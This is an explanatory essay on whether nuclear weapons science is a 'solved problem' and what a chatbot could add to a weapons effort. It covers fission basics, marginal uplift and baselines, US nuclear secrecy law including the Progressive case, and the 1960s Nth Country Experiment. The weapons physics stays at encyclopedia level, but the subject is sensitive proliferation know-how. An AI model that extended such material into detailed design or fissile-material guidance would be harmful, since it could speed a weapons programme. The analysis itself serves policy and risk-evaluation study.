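# Is nuclear weapons science a solved problem, and what could a chatbot add to it?

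## What does it mean to call nuclear weapons science a solved problem?

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from reactions in atomic nuclei rather than from chemical reactions. The United States, working with Britain and Canada, built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki in August 1945. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Much of the science behind the 1945 bombs is available in public libraries, so people disagree about whether a chatbot that can explain it makes anyone more dangerous.

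In October 2025, the magazine Wired gave the sceptical view that making nuclear weapons is "a solved problem", noting that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot. The article was about a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations, in this case as concerning or benign. The AI company Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the classifier already runs on conversations with the chatbot Claude.

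Some people conclude from this that a chatbot can add nothing dangerous, but that depends heavily on what "solved" means. Engineers usually call a problem solved when somebody has found a method that works. The next person still needs money, equipment and skill, but no new discovery. The large jet engine is a solved problem in this sense. Undergraduate textbooks explain the principles, but only a handful of companies can make one.

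### The science of 1945

The first bombs worked by fission. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium and splits it into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splits multiplies with each generation in a growing chain reaction. Operators of a power reactor hold the reaction steady, but in a bomb it grows exponentially until the energy blows the material apart, which stops the reaction.

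Very few materials can do this. The ones that matter here are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, together called fissile material, and every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them. Natural uranium will not work, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so both have to come from industrial plants.

A fission weapon abruptly changes its fissile material from a state that cannot sustain a growing chain reaction to one that can. The gun type, which destroyed Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium into another. The implosion type, which destroyed Nagasaki, uses chemical explosives to compress plutonium. Bombs like these from 1945, whose energy comes only from splitting heavy nuclei, are called first-generation fission weapons.

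Thermonuclear weapons, which came later, use a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and their yield can be far larger. Developing them took years, even for governments that had already built a fission bomb and employed the people who had built it. The United States tested its first fission weapon in 1945 and its first thermonuclear device of more than a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT) in 1952. The same step took the Soviet Union six years, Britain five, France eight and China three. India first tested a fission device in 1974, and outside experts still question its claim to have tested a thermonuclear one in 1998. Nobody has independently confirmed North Korea's similar claims. So "80 years old" accurately describes first-generation fission weapons but very little in a modern arsenal.

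### What a weapons effort consists of

Physics is only one part of the work. A nuclear weapons programme must also turn the principle into a design that specifies every part. It must obtain fissile material, which takes up most of the large scientific and industrial complex it needs: enrichment plants for uranium, or reactors and reprocessing plants for plutonium. It must manufacture and assemble the components. It needs some reason to be confident that the weapon will work, which governments have mostly got from test explosions (more than 2,000 since 1945). It also needs a means of delivery, which for the established powers means missiles and aircraft.

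A weapon requires all of these parts, and even an excellent design cannot make up for a lack of plutonium. The parts also differ in how much they consist of information. Physics is nearly all information and design mostly is, but fissile material is a physical substance that somebody has to make, buy or steal. Because a chatbot provides information, it can discuss every part of the work, but its usefulness varies greatly from part to part.

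### Four readings of "solved"

With the parts laid out, the phrase "a solved problem" turns out to cover at least four different claims:

- Physicists know the principles on which nuclear weapons work.
- Several states have built them.
- Capable newcomers, meaning trained people with no weapons experience, could design one from public sources.
- Anyone could build one.

A general encyclopedia is enough evidence that the principles of nuclear weapons science are a solved problem. The account of fission given above has been public since 1945, and nobody disputes it. The claim should be limited to principles because governments still keep many of the details secret.

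It is just as certain that states have built nuclear weapons, as their tests and arsenals show. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the world total at an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. They belong to the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, though Israel does not acknowledge having any. South Africa also built a few and later dismantled them. North Korea built its weapons despite being poor and isolated. SIPRI estimates that it has assembled around 60 warheads, holds enough fissile material for at least 30 more and is speeding up production.

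It is hard to tell from these numbers how difficult nuclear weapons are to build. Only nine states have them after 80 years, but most governments have never seriously tried to build them, and others have had reasons to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by Herzog and David Allison (2025), credits a robust nonproliferation regime (the treaties, inspections and export controls that discourage the spread of these weapons) with containing them to nine states. If that is right, the number is small for political as well as technical reasons.

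Iran shows how hard it is to separate technical difficulty from a decision to stop. It has been building uranium enrichment plants since the early 2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) summarises past US intelligence assessments, which held that Iran had halted its weapons programme and had not mastered all the technologies a weapon requires, but had the capacity to produce weapons at some point. The missing technologies may therefore reflect difficulty or a decision to stop working on them, and probably reflect both. The programme's present status is unclear, and international inspectors left after the American and Israeli airstrikes of June 2025. Still, the case shows that a government can know the principles, employ the scientists and own the plants without being able to produce a weapon yet.

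The claim about newcomers needs a different kind of test, in which capable people work only from public sources and experienced weapon designers judge what they produce. The US government ran one in the 1960s, called the Nth Country Experiment. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as an average physics student or worse, also produced a weapon design on paper using only public information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats this as a demonstration of how easy such a design is, and reports that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute.

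This story is suggestive, but it shows less than people often conclude from it. Nobody built the device, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Its classification is only weak evidence that it would have, because officials may have good reason to restrict even a flawed design. A Princeton physics student, even one who is modest about his grades, also has more relevant training than most people. The story supports the claim that a capable newcomer may get a long way on paper, but it provides no evidence about the rest of the work.

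The remaining claim is that anyone could build a nuclear weapon. A weapon built without a government's industry would be evidence for this, but no such case is publicly known. That doesn't disprove the claim, since few groups have tried and police and intelligence services work to stop those that do. But the claim also needs an explanation of how a small group would get fissile material, make the components and gain any confidence in the result. Neither the age of the science nor Phillips's paper provides one.

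### Where the argument slips

People who argue that a chatbot can add nothing dangerous tend to move through all four readings without acknowledging that the meaning has changed. They say that the science is public, that states have used it to build weapons, and that even a student can produce a design from it. They conclude that anyone who wants a bomb can already have one, so a chatbot has nothing to add.

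The conclusion would follow if the last reading were true, because people who could already build a weapon unaided would gain little from a machine that explained how. But the evidence for the earlier readings does not support the last one. The states that succeeded had budgets, territory and years to work on the problem. The student only designed a weapon. Obtaining the fissile material, manufacturing the weapon and making sure it works are omitted from the argument, although they make up most of the job.

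Confusing design with construction can also lead to alarm. Someone might conclude that if a chatbot helps a student understand or even sketch a weapon, the student will end up with a bomb. Anyone who rejects the reassuring argument for this confusion has to reject the alarmed one as well.

The remark about North Korea has a separate weakness. North Korea's success shows that a determined state can build nuclear weapons without AI, but unnecessary help can still save years. How much time, if any, a language model would save a weapons programme is an empirical question that we can't answer from North Korea's history.

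### Two kinds of actor

Most of the literature distinguishes two kinds of actor. A state programme is a government's organised effort to acquire nuclear weapons. It can draw on taxes, universities, an existing industry and land that it controls, and it can continue for decades. A non-state actor has no automatic access to any of these. The standard legal definition comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* quotes it as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers smugglers and rogue businesses as well as terrorist organisations. For judging what a chatbot could add, a group's lack of a government's industry and territory matters more than its legal status.

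The law adds to the practical difficulty. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear weapons, to account for and guard the relevant materials, and to police its borders and exports. By January 2023, 185 states had submitted a first report on their measures, though according to the United Nations page, a tick in the committee's records does not mean a state has fully met its obligations. Even so, a non-state actor has to hide its work from the state it lives in, whereas a state programme has to hide, at most, from other states.

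*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, uses a gate to represent the point at which a harmful outcome, such as a finished nuclear weapon, becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents the difficulty of the outcome, not its severity. Each actor arrives with a ladder partly built from money, expertise, facilities, materials and personnel, and AI may supply some of the missing rungs. According to CSIS, a model may explain uranium enrichment but doesn't supply centrifuges (the machines that do the enriching) or fissile material. A novice with a very good chatbot is therefore still near the bottom of the ladder. A state that already owns the plants might be missing only a few rungs, some of which information could supply.

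### Marginal uplift and the baseline

What AI adds to the ladder is called marginal uplift, which is the gain in an actor's chance or speed of success beyond what that actor could manage without the AI system. The baseline is whatever the actor could draw on anyway. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the advantage a determined user gets from a model relative to public documents, search engines and ordinary software. They express it as a ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, and they insist that the comparison group should have those ordinary tools. People without a search engine would do badly, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

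The idea changes which chatbot answers should cause concern. Suppose a student asks how a chain reaction works and gets a correct, clear reply. The student could have found the same explanation in an encyclopedia in five minutes, so the uplift is close to zero, even though the topic sounds alarming. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, can easily miss this. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that testers usually stop once the harmful content appears, and rarely report checking what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

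It also explains why "the information is public" is a good argument but does not settle the matter. Public information belongs in the baseline, so a model that only repeats it adds little. But the baseline for a given actor is what that actor can find, understand and use, which may be much less than what has been published. How large that gap is for nuclear weapons, and for whom, has to be assessed case by case.

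Measuring what a chatbot adds also requires choosing a baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes the usual baseline as an actor with no AI model at all, and considers this approach generally sensible. It also finds that some companies have begun to compare their models with competitors' models, under policies that let them relax their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two options pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already on the market. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

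The difference can be large. If four hypothetical releases in a row each cut the time a research task takes by 15 per cent, each would look like a modest update compared with its predecessor, but the fourth would cut the time nearly in half compared with having none of them.

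## What has been published, and what is still secret?

Companies train chatbots mostly on public text, so a model can draw on roughly what governments have released about nuclear weapons, which its users could also look up without it. Every nuclear state keeps secrets, but the American record is the best documented, and the United States has an unusual law on nuclear secrecy.

### How the physics became public

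The discovery behind the bomb was never secret. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result, and by the spring of 1939 many physicists could see that a bomb might be possible. The first secrecy came from the physicists themselves, as Quist describes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. In February 1939 the Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard began pressing colleagues to hold back results that might help Nazi Germany. By June 1940 American scientists had, without government urging, set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them.

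One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong, gave up on graphite and spent the rest of the war short of the alternative, heavy water. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. Withholding a single fact can delay a rival by years, even when the science around it is public.

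The government published its own account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it, and it became known as the Smyth Report. Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, followed a written rule about what to include. They could include information that helped readers understand the project or had real scientific interest, provided that competent scientists already knew it or could work it out once they knew that the bomb had succeeded. They could also include material with no real bearing on making bombs, and anything that a small team in a good college laboratory could discover within a year.

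The one-year condition is close to a test of marginal uplift, since Smyth and Tolman had to ask how much time publication would save somebody else. The report was also meant to set a limit on what could be disclosed. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more would face penalties under the Espionage Act. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data: The History of Nuclear Secrecy in the United States* (2021), treats the report as a tool of secrecy as well as publicity.

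The rule allowed much of the physics but excluded most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, so the first official history made the bomb look mainly like an achievement of physicists. That choice probably contributed to the belief that nuclear weapons are a solved problem because the physics is public. The report also left out implosion altogether. Officials released the bare idea in 1951, for the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg on charges of conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union.

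A much larger release followed President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted American companies and friendly countries to develop nuclear power, which was hard to do without secret information. Officials had previously assumed that helping a country build reactors also helped it build bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them give that help and rely on safeguards, meaning checks against diverting material to military use. Quist sees this as implicitly accepting that some recipients might make weapons anyway.

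Congress also loosened the test for declassification in 1954. Officials could previously release nuclear information only if doing so would not harm national security, but now they could release it if there was no "undue risk", which left more room for judgement. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from dozens of countries exchanged reactor research that had until recently been secret.

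After the Cold War, the reasons for openness changed. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed about 200 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced, along with figures on its plutonium production. This helped citizens and historians judge the consequences of the arms race, but it was of little use to anyone building a bomb. In 1998 and 1999, however, Congress ordered officials to search files already open to the public for nuclear secrets released by mistake.

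### What the United States still protects

The current federal regulation, *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, lists the areas that officials presume secret and those they presume open. (RD stands for Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are two categories split off from it.) Several subjects appear on both lists, with the general part open and the detailed part secret.

| Subject | Presumed open | Presumed secret |
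|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Basic science; the general effects of nuclear explosions | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons |
| Weapons materials | General descriptions of how plants produce them | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Tests and simulation | The fact, time, place and approximate yield of US tests | Material properties in a nuclear explosion, where mainly useful for weapons work |
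| Safety and control | The fact that weapons have safety features | Vulnerabilities to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorised use |

Officials protect thermonuclear and other advanced designs because few countries have them and a correct description could spare another government years of failed attempts. Detailed designs stay secret after a weapon is retired, and Restricted Data has no automatic expiry date, unlike some other American secrets. Even the detailed designs of the 1945 bombs are therefore still secret by default.

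The secrecy around weapons materials has a similar purpose. Producing fissile material is the largest part of building a weapon, so the details that make a plant work would help a newcomer more than almost any other written information. The regulation treats most information on civilian power reactors as open, but it makes an exception for enrichment because the plants that enrich uranium for power stations use technology that could also enrich it for weapons.

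Test data and simulation codes (programs that model a weapon's behaviour) help a government judge whether its weapons work without new nuclear test explosions. The United States has not carried out such a test since 1992. Its laboratories judge whether weapons still work partly by comparing simulations with results from more than a thousand earlier tests. A government without such a record would have to test, which other countries would probably detect, or accept more doubt about its weapons. American codes and data could reduce that doubt.

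Safety and control devices are meant to prevent accidents and unauthorised use. Knowing their weak points could help someone who had stolen a weapon, or an enemy trying to disable one, but not a group trying to build its own. The same is true of several American secrets, including the specific capabilities of weapons in service, which interest rival militaries more than newcomers. A great deal remains secret, but that does not show how much of it a maker of first-generation fission weapons would need.

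The regulation also requires officials to weigh the case for release. They consider whether a fact is so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system, whether releasing it would help adversaries or terrorists, and whether publication would benefit public discussion or the economy. They may not classify new information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified, or use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

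### The born-secret doctrine

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Under the born-secret doctrine, anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it. Most American secrets start as ordinary information that an official then decides to classify, and according to Quist, no other kind is secret from the start.

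Congress had first considered a narrower law. A draft from December 1945 would have restricted only technical information related to basic science and left the science itself free, but legislators struggled to draw a line between them. News of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 then strengthened the case for controlling everything. The 1954 Act kept the doctrine, explicitly added weapon design to the definition, and let officials move information about the military use of weapons into a looser category, now called Formerly Restricted Data.

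The definition also covers private work, so a person with no connection to the government can produce Restricted Data. Quist points out the odd result that its creator might then have no right to possess it. The Act forbids communicating the idea to people without authorisation, but it doesn't forbid having the idea.

For a long time officials relied mainly on requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on uranium centrifuges when the commission asked them to. In 2001 the Energy Secretary determined that some privately generated information about a laser process for separating isotopes was Restricted Data, the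 first such decision under regulations issued in 1998.

Despite the name "born secret", classification is not fully automatic in current practice. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly, though they can leave out the details. To be classified, new information must both fit the definition and pose an undue risk. Officials presume that it is secret until they have reviewed it, according to the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

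These rules are hard to reconcile with the Act. Quist, writing about an earlier version of them, argued that Congress gave officials the power to declassify Restricted Data but not to decide what belongs in that category. So it is unclear whether a private person's new idea is secret immediately or only after the Secretary signs.

### The Progressive case

The government has sued only once to stop a private party from publishing Restricted Data. In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article on how hydrogen bombs work and asked officials to check its accuracy. The writer, Howard Morland, had drawn on public material and on interviews with scientists and department employees. Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

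The government argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It also argued that public facts could become restricted when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", if the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same information, that other countries already had it or could get it, and that the danger was conjecture.

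In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked publication while the case continued. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since the work takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American success. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously harm free speech, but that courts could correct that mistake later, while a nuclear war would be irreversible.

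Warren's claim that the article would help a medium-sized country was less well supported than his point about the basement, because the evidence for it was sworn statements from experts who disagreed with one another. Bethe now supported the government, although it had cut his own article in 1950. The defence relied on an affidavit that used Bethe's article as a source.

The case ended without a final ruling. A newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with essentially the same information. An order against The Progressive could no longer keep it secret, so the government dropped the lawsuit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the appeal on 1 October with a bare dismissal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine printed Morland's article in November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

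Parker regards Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US courts might treat restrictions on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) are more cautious. They point out that the opinion does not bind courts elsewhere and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret doctrine. Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, and his court never reached a final judgment.

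The government has been reluctant to bring similar cases since. Mark and Scher explain that a trial over leaked secrets can expose more of them, so officials often prefer administrative penalties. Even leaks that include Restricted Data have usually led to charges under the Espionage Act instead.

### How public facts can add up to a secret

The government's second argument in 1979 was a version of a wider principle called classification by compilation. Under the executive order that governs ordinary national security secrets, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a sensitive relationship that none of them reveals alone. The Department of Energy's nuclear regulations also allow classification by compilation.

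A simple example is a warship's departure. Suppose one local newspaper reports that a naval base has cancelled leave, another that the harbour will close on Saturday, and a third that a supplier has received an unusually large food order. Each item is harmless, but a reader who puts them together may learn when the ship will sail.

Public writing on nuclear weapons mixes facts with mistakes and guesses, so much of what a compiler adds is picking out the parts that are correct and belong together. Warren observed that Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise relevant information, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He compared this with the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Hardly any of the millions of people who could see that photograph could have made the same calculation.

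This matters for language models because combining scattered information is one of their main uses. If a model could also supply the judgement Warren described, it would make some public facts more dangerous than they were when scattered. But a model can combine a true statement with a false one as fluently as it combines two true ones, and a reader who can't tell the difference may pursue an approach that doesn't work. Even a correct compilation would leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice.

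Developers cannot easily check whether a chatbot's answer contains secret information. The guides that tell officials what is secret may be classified, and officials with access have a "no comment" policy on nuclear secrets that appear in public. Even confirming that an answer is right would reveal information. The Progressive's editors had this problem when they asked the Department of Energy to check their facts, and by suing, the government then showed publicly that it took the article seriously. NNSA has partly avoided the problem in its work with Anthropic by sharing a list of risk indicators instead of the underlying secrets.

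### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, think it could. They point to the definition, which covers information on weapon design no matter who produces it or how. They also cite the Progressive case, in which a court restrained a writer who, by their account, had combined publicly available material in a new way. They argue that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear weapon might likewise be communicating Restricted Data, and they see a high chance of liability even if the model drew only on public sources.

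Intent is an obvious difficulty. The Act applies to people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. A company offering a general-purpose chatbot would presumably deny both. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren more or less inferred the editors' "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. A company that had publicly warned about nuclear misuse of its models, as Anthropic did in October 2024, would find it harder to claim that it didn't know the risk.

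The argument is plausible for a detailed and accurate weapon design, but the Progressive case supports it less firmly than Zhang and Henderson suggest. Warren found that Morland's article contained concepts that were not public and were vital to the working of the bomb, so it did more than rearrange public facts. No court has decided a case in which every fact was public and only the combination was new, which is the situation most relevant to a chatbot.

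Congress excluded declassified data from the definition, so a chatbot that explains fission at an encyclopedia's level communicates nothing restricted. The doctrine becomes relevant when an answer goes beyond what officials have released. Officials can still restrict new information in a subject they have opened up, unless it has spread widely in open literature. To restrict private material, though, current rules call for a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who could not realistically make one for every conversation.

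It is also unclear who would be responsible. The developer built the model, but the user asked the question and may have rejected several wrong answers before reaching a right one. Morland knew what he was writing and planned to publish it, whereas a developer may never see its model's answer and the user may not realise that it contains anything secret.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They also warn that the federal Act may override state laws that cover the same risk. But they doubt whether controlling information is the right approach. If ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, they suggest, governments might do better to intervene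 at a later stage. For nuclear weapons, that would presumably mean guarding fissile material more closely.

### The free-speech objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government restrictions on speech, so it does not stop a private company from making its chatbot refuse certain questions. It could apply if the government ordered those refusals or banned the release of a model.

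Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text that people create with language models, though they don't think that a model itself has rights, at least under present law. They argue that a person who uses a model to express something is still speaking, even if the model distorts the message. Readers have rights too, which is partly why the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda. A critic could object that a user who asks a question has not expressed the answer, but Mark and Scher doubt that this sort of objection would persuade a court.

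If the text is speech, blocking it in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. This standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Few chatbot answers about nuclear physics would come close to meeting that standard. An accurate thermonuclear design might, and Mark and Scher note that the government can point to direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do. They are much less confident about restraints based on more speculative dangers from AI.

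The government might have more success with a licensing system that required developers to test their models before release. Mark and Scher think courts could accept one if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to judicial review, and if the government had to justify any refusal. They cite the 2010 case *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. A narrow rule against detailed help with weapons would have a better chance than a broad one.

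The more serious problem with the born-secret doctrine is its breadth. It covers "all data" on the design of weapons, which could include the work of historians and arms control researchers, and a cautious company might block far more than officials would restrict. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that citizens need such information to judge nuclear policy. Warren saw no reason they needed the technical details. He was probably right about most readers, but outside experts who check official claims about weapons and their safety sometimes need those details, and a broad rule would silence them too.

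### Closed and open-weight models

How a company releases its model affects the law and the practical options. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, and users see only its answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which are the numbers training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

Zhang and Henderson think the born-secret doctrine might apply differently to closed models and models with published weights. If the developer of a closed model can filter its output, perhaps only a particular answer would be Restricted Data. If someone could extract nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights, or the part that encodes those secrets, might be born secret. It would be strange to apply the doctrine to a file of numbers that nobody can read, and no court has considered the question.

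The free-speech claim is probably weaker for weights than for answers. Mark and Scher compare weights with object code, the form of a program that machines run and people don't normally read. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about encryption software, judges gave some protection to code that people use to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher read the case as not extending that protection to object code. They likewise expect the law to protect the algorithms that AI researchers write and discuss, but not the weights. They stress that the law on software as speech remains unsettled.

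Timing is a greater obstacle. Once people have copied a model's weights, an order against the developer would achieve no more than the order against The Progressive did after the Press Connection had printed the letter. The government would have to ask a court for a prior restraint before release, based on a prediction of what the model would disclose, and it may have only test results to support that prediction.

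The developer of a closed model, whose weights are private, can still change the filters or cut off a user after a problem appears. But private weights don't prevent the model from revealing sensitive information in its answers. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, makes this point about export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. A foreign user may be able to get controlled technical information by questioning a public chatbot.

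## Can newcomers design a weapon from public sources?

Keeping weapon designs secret achieves little if outsiders can work them out. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, tested whether they could. It asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a weapon using only unclassified sources.

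The project's name, the Nth Country Experiment, came from a worry about how many countries would get the bomb. In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts asked which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France tested one in 1960, and the analysts began to speak of an "Nth country" because they couldn't tell how many more would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, thinks Livermore's managers probably saw the experiment as useful given these concerns, but says their reasons need more research.

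### How the experiment worked

In May 1964 the laboratory proposed the project to two new arrivals, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at Livermore. Dobson had worked on nuclear physics, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that none of them had training in the specialised physics that weapon designers use, or knew much about reactors. James Frank, who edited the project's reports, was an experienced Livermore weapon designer.

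They had to produce a "credible" design for a fission weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. Nobody told them how large a yield that meant. The proposal said only that a few such weapons should have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations.

The organisers left most of a weapons programme out of the experiment. They ignored political obstacles, including treaties, and the production of fissile material, which they considered the first major technical problem. They also ruled out engineering and manufacture. That left the design, which they thought two or three physicists could tackle.

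The physicists could read anything unclassified but had to avoid all classified information. They still needed security clearances, because under the born-secret doctrine any weapon design they produced would be secret. The laboratory kept them apart from its other staff, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. Frank said this was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

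The physicists could also ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments. The staff used only information and techniques from the open literature, and returned the results of calculations but not the computer programs. They never volunteered information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston, but not that the tourist is driving the wrong way. He and his colleagues knew that this arrangement might slow the physicists down and that a real government's scientists would work differently.

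The laboratory had expected the project to take a year, but it took nearly three. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it on the final report and other documents. Selden recalled that they kept underestimating how long things would take. He and Dobson also thought that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

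They designed a plutonium implosion weapon, partly because they found it the more challenging and appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, thought this was a logical choice for scientists but noted that a government might care more about quick results. The three years they took are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government in a hurry could have designed a weapon.

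In April 1967, Livermore's test group ran a "hypothetical test" of the design, in which it told the physicists to assume their device had been tested and gave them results.

### What the rest would have cost

One of the project's supporting papers, by C. R. Henry, estimated what a country would need besides physicists to make five to ten weapons a year. Henry identified plutonium as the main expense. He estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. (Prices have risen roughly tenfold since then.)

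The design had taken about three person-years, so Henry's plant would have used around a hundred times as much labour every year. If the physicists had finished in half the time, the country would have saved six months' pay for three people. It might also have got its weapon sooner, but only if it was waiting for the design rather than for plutonium.

### The case that the design worked

Livermore described the experiment as a success. Dobson and Selden spent much of the next year or so presenting it at secret briefings, in the style of a television news programme. Their audiences included the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In his introduction, Frank said that two facts were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Almost anything more specific was secret.

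Others who heard about the work repeated that judgement. Robert Fulton, a State Department official who had attended an early briefing, invited colleagues to another in December 1967. He told them that three young physicists, working part-time, had achieved a "workable" weapon design in about three years. The physicists also thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a thermonuclear weapon that would be credible without one.

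The best-known evidence comes from interviews Dobson and Selden gave to journalists decades later. Dobson recalled that after their last briefing at Livermore, Frank told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Frank was well qualified to judge, because he had played a central role in developing the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile.

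But Dobson's memory does not quite match the laboratory's records. He and Selden told the journalists that they learned whether the design would work only after that last briefing, in 1968. According to Dobson and colleagues, the laboratory gave them the results of the hypothetical test in April 1967. On 10 April, the committee held a small party for them to celebrate the arrival of a sixth nuclear power, with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Perhaps the April results did not give the yield directly, or perhaps Dobson had merged two occasions. Either way, the public knows of Frank's verdict only from Dobson's memory of a conversation about 35 years earlier.

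Popular accounts have tended to oversimplify the result. According to the summary that introduces Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the experiment showed that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb, although Dobson had a PhD in nuclear physics. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) makes the broader claim that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. It also credits the Pentagon with launching the project. Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) had already corrected a similar error in the Guardian, pointing out that Livermore was a civilian laboratory under the Atomic Energy Commission.

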